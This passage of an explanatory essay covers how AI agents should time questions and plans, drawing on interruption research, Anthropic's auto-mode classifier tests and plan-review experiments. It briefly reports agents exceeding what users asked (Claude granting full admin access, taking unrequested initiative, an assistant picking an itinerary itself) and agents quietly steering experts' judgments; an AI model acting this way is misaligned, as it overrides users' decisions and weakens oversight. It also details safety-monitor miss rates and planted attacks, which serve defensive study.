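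Even if early answers are worth more, people may not be able to give all of them early. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, studied conversations between clients and freelance programmers on projects worth at least $4,000. Where requirements missing from the first request came out later, on average 69% of them did so in the first quarter of the conversation. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to settle things at the start, but it leaves almost a third for later. (The timestamps don't show when the programming began, so some of that third may still have come before it.)

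### The old argument about late changes in software

Software engineers had this dispute long before AI agents existed. In a 1981 textbook, Barry Boehm plotted the cost of fixing an error, using data from projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. For large systems, the cost rose about a hundredfold between the requirements stage and delivery. The reasoning is the same as for commitment. One wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, along with their tests and manuals. People who cite Boehm tend to forget that his curve for small projects was much flatter.

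*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation back to Boehm. In one published table of nine supposed studies, only Boehm's used data from real projects, and several of the others were made-up examples. The paper then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers logged their working time by the minute and recorded when each error arose and when it was removed.

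Any rise they found was far smaller than a hundredfold. A typical requirements error took 13 minutes to deal with if a developer caught it in a requirements review, 10 minutes in tests of individual components, 33 minutes when the team first combined its code, and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. The only statistically reliable increase in their comparisons was for errors made in planning, which took 8 minutes to deal with in a requirements review and 24 minutes in component tests.

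The 33 minutes are still two and a half times the 13, and the times varied so much that the statistical test could have missed a real difference of that size. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took more than 42 minutes each at the first review and more than 126 minutes each in tests of the whole system. So the results rule out a general rule that late changes are ruinous, but they are consistent with a moderate rise in time and an occasional error that takes far longer.

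The projects were also favourable. Most were small, with a median team of six or seven people, and all used a method that makes developers check their work at every stage. An agent that guesses at step 12 and doesn't check the guess again until step 39 works quite differently. But it can redo a step in seconds, and Menzies and colleagues suggest that tools that make large revisions easier may be one reason the old curve no longer holds.

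Their data stop at delivery, but some of the most alarming older figures concern errors that customers found afterwards. In the charity example, delivery is step 40, when the messages go out to the families. If the manager explains "R2" after step 39, the agent has to redo at most 15 steps, but an hour later the families will already have their messages.

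## What does an interruption cost the person?

The best policy for the donor job depended on an invented number, the 6 minutes that the manager loses to each interruption. Research on interruption can't supply the right number for her, but it explains why interruptions take up time and shows that the same question can disturb her much more at one moment than at another.

### Why it's hard to pick up a task again

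After answering an agent's question, the manager has to remember what she was about to write in her grant application. The time she needs to take up the task again is called the resumption lag. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain it as ordinary forgetting. Earlier theories often treated unfinished goals as a stack, in which finishing the top one always uncovers the next. In Altmann and Trafton's theory, a goal fades like any other memory. Each has a level of activation, and the person acts on whichever goal is most active when she asks herself what she is doing. They write the activation as

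$$m=\ln\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *n* is the number of times she has called the goal to mind and *T* is its age.

Suppose she concentrates on a goal for a second and a half. In the theory, she retrieves it 15 times, once every tenth of a second. If *T* is also in tenths of a second, her goal starts with an activation of about 1.35. If nothing brings it to mind again, its activation falls to zero, the threshold for retrieving it, after 22.5 seconds. Concentrating for twice as long would make the goal last four times as long, but a stronger goal also interferes with later ones. Altmann and Trafton tested the model on people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, so these times don't apply to grant applications, though goals probably fade quickly there too.

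A cue, such as a half-typed sentence, can bring a faded goal back to mind. The person must have linked the cue to the goal before leaving the task, and must see it again on returning. Altmann and Trafton therefore think that the moments between an alert and the interruption are critical. While a phone rings, you can finish a sentence or note where you are. In an experiment, people who got eight seconds' warning prepared more and resumed faster than people who got none, though the unwarned group improved with practice. An agent can give the manager time to prepare by showing a small notice first, instead of covering her application with a question.

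Sometimes people don't resume the interrupted task. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes how an air traffic controller in Detroit interrupted an airline crew partway through their preflight checklist. The crew never went back to it, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles and found that they took longer to resume their goal after longer or more complex interruptions. This is a problem for batching, because the donor calculation assumed that the manager loses 6 minutes however many questions she answers. Holding the question about duplicates saved 3.4 minutes, but that saving would disappear if answering two questions in one sitting added more than that to the time she needs to get back into her application. We can't tell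 from a study of simple puzzles whether it would add that much.

An agent's question also makes her resume a second task, the donor job, which she may not have thought about for an hour. The agent can help her remember it by including cues in the question. For example, "I found two Robert Hales at 14 Mill Lane while merging duplicates" will remind her of more than "How should I treat partial matches?" If she approved a plan beforehand, the agent can also use the plan's wording, because she already associates it with the job, whereas labels the agent made up during the task can't remind her of anything.

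### Where the 23 minutes come from

People often say it takes about 23 minutes to get back to a task after an interruption, usually citing Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine. If the manager really lost 23 minutes to each question, the agent should hold back nearly all of them. For example, if its guess had a 40% chance of being wrong, it should hold any question where a wrong guess would take less than 57 minutes to fix.

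*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports no such resumption time. Its figure of 22.77 minutes is how long participants in the experiment took to answer a set of emails without interruption.

The 23 minutes more likely come from Mark's earlier observations in offices, which she discussed in an interview with Gallup. According to the New York Times Magazine's *Meet the Life Hackers* (2005), two West Coast technology firms let her study their employees starting in 2004. Her student Victor Gonzalez spent more than 1,000 hours watching employees work, noting how often they were interrupted and how long they worked on each task.

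An observer can time how long someone stays away from a task, but not how much of that time goes into regaining concentration. Suppose the manager answers the agent in a minute, takes a call from a donor, makes coffee, and returns to her application 23 minutes after she left it. The question interrupted her, but she spent most of that time on other things, including a call she would have had to take anyway, so she lost far less than 23 minutes to the question.

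Gallup also reports Mark's finding that people interrupt themselves as often as others interrupt them. So even if the agent doesn't interrupt the manager, she may leave her application to check on the job, especially if she has heard nothing. A brief notice that the agent is still working can reassure her without requiring a reply.

Programmers have a similar rule of thumb, that it takes 15 minutes or more to get back to work after an interruption. *Programmer Interrupted* reports this figure and says that interviews with programmers produce a similar one. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analysed recordings of 10,000 sessions by 86 programmers. The programmers resumed programming within a minute of an interruption in only 10% of the sessions, and started editing without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7%.

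These figures show that programmers rarely pick up exactly where they left off, but they don't establish the 15 minutes. It's hard to tell from the recordings whether someone who reads code for five minutes before changing anything is recovering what she knew before the interruption or doing reading that the next change required anyway.

Programmers prepare for interruptions if they can. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes, kept in several media. This fits the theory that people need a cue from before the break to resume a task. An agent that interrupts without warning gives them no time to write a note.

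### Working faster under more strain

In an experiment by Mark and colleagues, 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager back from holiday with 12 emails to answer. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message, and they had to respond at once. In one of these rounds, the questions were also about human resources, such as how many employees were in that day. In the other, they were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

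| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails, in minutes | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort, out of 20 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The participants spent about two minutes less on the emails when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and they were no less accurate or polite. These times exclude time spent handling the interruptions, so the participants may still have finished later. Mark and colleagues think that people speed up and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose. Working this way increased their stress, frustration and effort after only about 20 minutes. If an agent measured only time spent on the main task, the interruptions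 would look helpful.

People worked equally fast whether or not the question was on the same topic as their task. In an earlier field study by Mark, office workers had described interruptions on the same topic as helpful and others as disruptive. Based on the experiment, the agent has no strong reason to save its questions about donors until the manager is working on something related to donors.

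The task was easy to resume, though. Twelve emails in 23 minutes is less than two minutes each, so participants rarely had much to remember when they came back. Someone halfway through an argument in a grant application has more to remember. *Programmer Interrupted* cites an estimate that interrupted tasks take twice as long and contain twice as many errors. Both results could be right for different kinds of work, which is another reason to distrust any single number for the effect of an interruption.

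### Choosing the moment

The manager has less to hold in her head when she has just finished a section of her application than when she is in the middle of a sentence. A breakpoint is a moment between two parts of a task. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether interruptions at breakpoints disturb people less.

The researchers first showed 25 people recordings of three computer tasks and asked them to mark where one part ended and the next began. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be breakpoints many of these people agreed on, and that the worst would be in the middle of a part that different people had divided up differently. Sixteen other people then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarizing a short film clip, and searching a university website for a publication. Partway through, a news item filled the screen,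 and they had to choose a headline for it before going on.

In the editing task, the best moment to interrupt was just after a correction and the worst was during one. In the film task, the best was after writing the summary but before saving it, and the worst was during the film. Participants rated their annoyance 56% lower at the best moments than at the worst, and 43% lower than at random moments. They also felt less frustration and time pressure. These percentages imply that a random moment was only about 23% less annoying than the worst one, so an agent that ignores what the person is doing misses most of the possible reduction in annoyance.

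Participants also rated the program 43% more respectful of their task when it interrupted at a good moment than at the worst moments. That could matter for an agent, because people who find its questions rude may turn them off. But the timing had no significant effect on how well people thought they had done the task. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had 16 participants.

An experimenter watched each participant's screen and sent the interruption by hand at the right moment, but an agent has to detect the breakpoint itself. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, built statistical models to do this for tasks the models hadn't seen. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling small ones from large ones. Still, people felt less frustrated and reacted faster when the software held notifications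 until breakpoints than when it delivered them immediately.

Iqbal and Bailey also found that the right size of breakpoint depends on how relevant a notification is. Presumably the manager could take a question about the wording of her application between two sentences, while a question about duplicate donors should wait for the end of a section. This makes the weakness of Iqbal and Bailey's models more serious, because software that can't tell these pauses apart will sometimes interrupt too early.

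### Four ways to deliver a question

McFarlane compared four methods of interrupting people. His example is a person steering an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents watch for anything that might affect its mission. Under the immediate method, an agent that finds something makes the person deal with it at once. Under the negotiated method, the agent announces that it has found something, and the person decides when or whether to look. Under the mediated method, another program decides when the agents may interrupt. Under the scheduled method, the agents may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

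To compare them, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which diplomats jump from an embassy and the player moves stretcher-bearers to catch them. Each diplomat had to bounce at three different places to reach safety. From time to time the player also had to match coloured shapes, either by shape or colour. The matching tasks covered the game, which continued out of sight. Each round lasted four and a half minutes, with 59 diplomats and 80 matching tasks. Every participant tried all four methods, as well as each task alone, in 12 practice rounds and 12 that counted.

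With the immediate method, each matching task appeared as soon as it came up. With the negotiated method, a 0.15-second flash announced each task, and the player could open or hide the waiting tasks at any time. With the mediated method, a program counted the diplomats on the screen and generally held the matching tasks until there were few diplomats, without notifying the player that any tasks were waiting. The scheduled method released all the accumulated tasks once every 25 seconds. With every method except the negotiated one, the player had to clear all the waiting tasks before returning to the game.

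McFarlane turned the results into tentative guidelines. Where the table lists two methods together, he found no significant difference between them.

| What the designer wants | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main task | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Efficiency on the main task | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
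| Accurate answers to interruptions | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Fewest interruptions left unanswered | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Prompt answers | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Quick work once an interruption is open | Negotiated or scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest wrong key presses | Negotiated or scheduled | Immediate |
| A method that people like | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |
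| Predictable interruptions | Scheduled or negotiated | Immediate or mediated |

He recommends negotiation in general, and immediate interruption where small differences in promptness are critical.

The three policies for agents determine when the agent asks a question, and McFarlane's methods determine how the question reaches the person, so the same policy can be paired with different methods. For example, a mid-task question can take over the manager's screen, which is immediate interruption, or wait in the agent's window behind a small notice, which is negotiation. The agent stops in both cases, but the manager has to stop only when the question takes over her screen.

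An agent rarely needs to interrupt immediately, even when the stakes are high. Even the question about "R2" can wait, as long as the agent stops before step 40. The agent should take over her screen only if something is already going wrong, such as messages going out to the wrong people.

Negotiation suits the manager, but people who can put a question off often do, and in the experiment they left more matching tasks undone. An agent that stops work to ask may then wait all afternoon, so negotiation works best when the agent can continue with other steps in the meantime. This arrangement is close to the question queue, if the manager can see the queue and open it when she likes.

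A method is mediated if software chooses when to send the batch, as in bounded deferral. McFarlane noticed a flaw in his own mediated version. While players were matching shapes, the diplomats they couldn't see fell to the ground, so the screen was nearly empty when the game came back. The program treated this as a sign that the player was free and sent more matching tasks. An agent could easily make the same mistake if its question causes a pause and it treats that pause as a good time to ask another.

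Plan approval resembles the scheduled method because the person knows when the questions will come. A list of questions sent every day at noon is also scheduled. In the experiment, scheduling was the worst method for accuracy on the main task because the interruptions came regardless of what was happening in the game. The noon list likewise arrives regardless of what the manager is doing. Approval at the start of a job mostly avoids this problem because the manager is usually still at the screen.

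Participants' preferences varied widely, which the averages don't show. Seventeen preferred negotiation, seven mediation, six immediate interruption and five the schedule, and one gave no valid answer. A quarter of the participants ranked negotiation third or last. On several measures, people also performed best with the method they liked most, but how good they thought they were at handling interruptions did not predict their results. A product could therefore ask users which method they prefer, but it shouldn't rely on how they rate their own ability. Three participants suggested that software choose the moment by default and let users override it at any time.

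The game differed from office work in important ways. It had 80 matching tasks in four and a half minutes, or one every 3.4 seconds, while the agent in the donor job has only four questions. McFarlane cites an office study in which people took phone calls at once when calls were rare but began to negotiate when they were frequent, so the manager might be happy to answer four questions as they come. Her application also waits while she answers, but the diplomats in the game did not. Engineering students at one university were the largest group of participants.

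Even the possibility of an interruption changed how people played. Left alone, they took their time and planned each move. When an interruption could come at any moment, they moved the stretcher-bearers into place as early as they could and planned less carefully. Someone who expects a question from an agent at any minute may likewise avoid starting the difficult part of her application, and measuring how long she takes to resume work after a question would not reveal that loss.

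### Waiting, doing other work, or supervising several agents

If the manager is waiting for the agent, she has no other task to resume, so a question takes little more than the time to answer it. Mid-task questions work best in this situation. But if each of the 40 steps takes half a minute, she would spend 20 minutes watching to avoid interruptions over duplicates and "R2" that would take only 12 minutes by the earlier estimate. It makes sense to wait if the job takes a minute or two, and to do something else if it takes longer.

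Once the person is doing something else, a question from the agent interrupts that work, and she faces the full difficulty of resuming it. The agent therefore has good reason to batch its questions or wait for a breakpoint.

If she is supervising several agents, their questions are her main task. She no longer has an application to get back to, but she has to remember a different job for each question. The memory theory suggests that this will be hardest if the jobs are similar, because a cue works less well when it is linked to many goals. If three agents are each merging lists of donors, the words "possible duplicate" could refer to any of the three jobs.

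Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a figure called fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{unattended time}}{\text{attention time}}+1$$

Unattended time is how long a machine can usefully work alone, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one person can manage six agents, attending to the other five while the first runs.

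The estimate leaves out the time she needs to remember each job. If that takes 2 minutes, every visit takes 6 minutes instead of 4, and the fan-out falls to 20/6 + 1, or about four agents. The estimate also assumes that the agents take turns. Suppose instead that the agents' stretches of work and her replies keep their original averages but vary at random (with exponential distributions). With six agents, several will often need her at once. A question then waits nearly 6 minutes on average before she gets to it, and only about four agents are working on average, instead of the expected five. She is also idle almost a fifth of the time, in scattered gaps that are hard to use for anything else.

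With perfect timing, six agents would take up all her time. If she also has a grant application to write and wants to keep half of each 24-minute cycle for it, she has 12 minutes for the agents, which is enough for three. Even that assumes she loses no time switching between the application and the agents.

The most serious omission is the quality of the work. An agent can lengthen its unattended time by guessing instead of asking, which raises the fan-out even if the guesses are wrong. Suppose each agent saves up its questions, so that it runs for 40 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention. The fan-out rises from six to between seven and eight, but the formula doesn't count work the agents may have to redo. An agent that never asked anything would have an unlimited fan-out, so by this measure the manager could run any number of them, regardless of the quality of what they sent to her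 donors.

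## Do people examine what they approve?

Someone who supervises six agents has little time for each request, and the quickest way to clear the queue is to approve everything. The charity's manager can approve a plan or a permission prompt by pressing one key, without reading it.

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. A plan arrives once or twice in a job and is written in ordinary language, while a job can produce dozens of prompts showing commands the user may not fully understand. A plan also deals with decisions that people think of as their own. The manager has a view on whether to keep the giving history, but probably none on the command that copies it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions,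 found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left Claude most of the decisions about how to do it.

A high rejection rate doesn't show that reviewers find mistakes, however. Users may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something to add, and approve a flawed one because it looks fine. Suppose a fifth of all plans contain a serious mistake. Three very different reviewers would then reject about 39% of plans:

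| Reviewer | Rejects flawed plans | Rejects sound plans | Rejects overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most mistakes, and also asks for changes of taste | 80% | 29% | 39% |
| Rejects plans at random | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Cares about wording and misses the substance | 10% | 46% | 39% |

The low figure for prompts is just as hard to interpret, since most prompts may concern harmless commands. Testing whether people read what they approve requires showing them something they should refuse.

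### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

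Some of this is probably approval fatigue, which Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who click fastest also get through the most prompts, so they may make up a larger share of those who reach 50.

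Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came near the start of the session, so a prompt can fail as a check even before the user tires of it. They may have been used to approving everything in their own work, or may not have understood the command. They also had little to lose, since the files weren't theirs. Someone guarding her own donor records might do better, although people who know they are in an evaluation are presumably more careful than usual. Fatigue makes the problem worse. In the donor job, the only irreversible action is at step 40, so the manager would see it after 39 routine approvals.

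In this study, a person and a classifier together would have been only slightly safer than the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 937 commands and the testers refused six that it had allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because the commands that got past the classifier also looked less dangerous to people.

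A fair comparison also needs to count false alarms, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In the earlier Anthropic post's test on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier of the time blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. It did somewhat worse than 89% on real misbehaviour, missing 17%, or about nine, of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude took more initiative than the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The later study doesn't contradict that, because it compared the classifier with ordinary testers, few of whom can have been reviewing carefully.

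### The move to auto mode

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

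These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag the two modes equally often. Suppose they flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000, making auto mode slightly worse. If they flag auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage is larger than it looks. Users also choose their mode, so the two groups may do different kinds of work. Someone moving a live database might choose manual approval, and her sessions would contain more chances for serious harm however carefully she read the prompts.

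Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer prompts. In the same article, it promotes auto mode for longer unattended work and reports that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. However, outside firms ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

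On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the session returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

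Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission prompts. For these users, auto mode adds a check they didn't have before.

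It helps much less with the charity's "R2" problem. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorized. Sending the messages at step 40 is irreversible, but the manager asked for it, so the classifier might well allow it. In the version the earlier Anthropic post describes, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of files the agent has opened, so it couldn't detect from the archive that some of the donors have died. The manager still has to supply that information, in answer to a question or while reading a plan.

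### When people can edit the plan

No comparable test with planted errors seems to exist for Claude Code's plans. The closest evidence is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which gave 248 people an assistant for everyday tasks such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a March 2023 model far weaker than current ones, and the bank, airline and other services were simulated.

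The experiment had two stages, planning and execution, and at each stage participants either took part or watched the assistant work alone. Those who took part in planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the work began. Those who took part in execution saw each action before it ran, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with one of their own. Each of the four combinations had 60 to 64 people. Everyone did the same six tasks, and the assistant's original plan was flawed in three of them.

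Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to the right result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, the rate of trust works out at 87% for both flawed and sound plans. People who could edit were no better at telling which plans deserved their trust. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that the plans "looked fine", although a couple had clearly needed another look.

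However, the flaws were unusual. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions under one numbered step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second. In the repair task, the plan ended with an unnecessary step for which the software had no matching action. A tutorial had explained the format, but anyone might overlook these flaws, because the plans made sense as descriptions of what to do. Missing them is weaker evidence of inattention than failing to notice that a plan says "transfer current contact details" when you wanted the full giving history.

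The table shows how often each group got the right result:

| Task | Original plan | Assistant alone | Person in execution | Person in planning | Person in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
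| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing helped in a few currency exchanges, where the plan could only be fixed by splitting the overloaded step. It lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already sound. The effect was worst for the alarms, where success fell from about 92% to 79% when people could change the plan. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps about three times as often as they split them. Perhaps people with editing tools and a small bonus for good plans feel they ought to change something. If so, a reviewer's corrections are no better evidence of careful reading than her approval.

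The trip to Japan is the best argument here for involving people after the plan. The user wanted to visit a list of places, including the deer park at Nara on 4 October, and to stay in hotels under a certain price. The plan was correct, and it included a step to show the user several itineraries and ask her to choose one. At that step, the assistant usually chose an itinerary itself, and its choice didn't match the request. Reading the plan more carefully couldn't have prevented this, because the plan already included the right question. People who saw the choice before it took effect could correct it, and success rose from 6% to 23%.

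Even so, more than three quarters of those who had the chance to correct the itinerary ended with the wrong result. The proposed action, as printed in the paper, contained only the label "route-1", so participants had to compare the itinerary with the original request themselves. The trip to Japan was also hypothetical, and travellers spending their own money might have checked more carefully. The result supports asking at the unclear step, but it also shows that people can approve a concrete, well-timed request without examining it carefully.

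Involvement also made the tasks more demanding, and people who took part in a stage were less confident about it than those who watched. Across all six tasks, none of the four groups did clearly better than the others. With current models, the assistant would make fewer of these mistakes, so people would have less to correct and more opportunities to spoil a good plan. They might also expect fewer mistakes and check less carefully. An experiment with GPT-3.5 can't show how large those two effects would be.

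### When the agent recommends an answer

A clarifying question seems safer than a request for approval when the manager has to come up with her own answer. But agents often recommend an answer, as OpenAI's planning instructions for Codex require, and accepting a recommendation is very much like approving a plan.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much such recommendations matter. Anthropic summarized the experiment in October in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The researchers asked 50 people experienced in estimating cause and effect to analyse data with Claude Code and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for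 each decision, and participants didn't know this. According to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option but abandon it if the data clearly went against it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that, among those who had already taken a side before hearing the agent's arguments, 60% switched if the agent disagreed and 6% switched if it agreed. When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

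TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a sensible argument isn't the same as giving up your own judgment. The researchers had set the agents up to persuade, and neither option was wrong. The influence on the final recommendation was also weaker. Among participants whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Cornelißen adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

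The participants may have been wise to rely on the agent. Another 11 analysts, who chose to work without one, took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65, and six of them made serious errors in method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 had less experience on average, as Mediafax notes, so this isn't a fair test of the agent's benefits, but it's a reason not to treat all deference as a failure.

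The objection is less convincing when the agent needs to know what someone wants. A good argument can improve an analyst's choice of statistical method. The charity's agent asks the manager about the giving history because it doesn't know her preference, and if she simply takes its suggestion, it still doesn't know. The figures for people who had already taken a side give a rough idea of how much can get lost. Suppose the agent's recommendation matches her own view half the time. She keeps her view in 94% of those cases, and in 40% of the cases where the agent disagrees, which makes 67% overall. A coin flip would match her view 50% of the time, so much of what her answer could have told the agent has gone. (Some of the people who changed their minds may have had good reason to, in which case the loss is smaller.)

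This is a drawback of giving every question a recommended default. A recommendation makes sense when the agent has the relevant facts, as it does about the two conflicting donor lists. When the question is about the manager's preference, the agent would do better to describe the options evenly, or to let the manager answer first and then raise any problems. People who had already taken a side went along with the agent about 77% of the time, compared with 86% overall, so answering first may help a little. But people who volunteer a view probably hold it more firmly than people who have to be asked.

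Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent this sort of influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted it, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features. If the manager tells her trustees that she considered the plan carefully, she may be sincere and still have looked at little beyond the AI agent's summary.

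### What makes a plan easier to check

Length is the most obvious obstacle. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. The employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing. People who can't read everything will usually start at the top.

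Suppose the manager gives the 40-step donor plan four minutes. If she divides her time evenly, each step gets six seconds, including the merge at step 12 and the mailing at step 40. If the agent begins with the four steps that could do lasting damage or that depend on her preferences, she can spend a minute on each and leave the other 36 unread. One participant in the study by He and colleagues complained that the plans were far too detailed, and the researchers suggest letting users expand the details where they want them. None of these studies compared short plans with long ones, though, and a plan can be too short to check. The step "Merge duplicate records" takes a second to read but doesn't show the problem with the two Robert Hales.

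Showing what each step will do also helps. He and colleagues propose displaying the agent's predicted action next to each step of the plan, so that people can see how an edit would change it. In the currency task, a reader would have seen one transaction beside a step that described two. They also suggest that the agent first simulate the whole job, so that the person can check the outcome before deciding where to step in. For the donor job, the agent could prepare the mailing list without sending anything. The manager would see nothing wrong with "Send welcome message to all donors", but she would object to the list of 3,000 recipients if she happened to notice the name of a woman whose funeral she had attended. The agent could make such a name easier to notice by separately listing odd records, such as those with an unexplained code.

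Permission prompts also need to describe a command's effect in plain language. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role that would have granted full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A person reviewing the command would have needed to know what that role permits to see the problem, but anyone could have seen it in a prompt that read "this gives full control of the account; you asked for read-only access to billing".

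People can judge a plan reasonably well if they can follow its consequences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, gave 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Participants could see where the balls started, where they should end up, and each move in between, which was all they needed to check a plan. Half of the plans from GPT-4o, a model since superseded, were wrong, and participants judged 76% of its plans correctly without help. That is clearly better than guessing, but well short of reliable for such a small puzzle.

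Accuracy rose to 88% when participants read an explanation before accepting or rejecting the plan. However, the researchers wrote the explanations knowing the answer, and used them to tell participants whether the plan was right and, if not, where it failed. An agent that knew its plan was wrong would fix it instead of explaining it, so we can't tell from this experiment how well an agent's own explanations would work.

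In another part of the experiment, participants chose a point from which GPT-4o should rewrite its plan. They then judged only 69% of the plans correctly, while their trust in the planner rose slightly. Neither change was statistically significant with so few people. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants assumed a second attempt would be better and examined it less critically. A manager who asks for one change might approve the revised plan after checking only that change, so the agent should point out anything else it altered.

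Marking uncertain steps could direct the manager's attention where it is most useful. The plans that He and colleagues tested presented every step with the same confidence, and people trusted the bad plans as much as the good ones. A plan for the donor job could mark step 12 with "I haven't seen the duplicates yet, so this rule is a guess". The manager could read that in a few seconds and would know that approving the plan doesn't settle the question.

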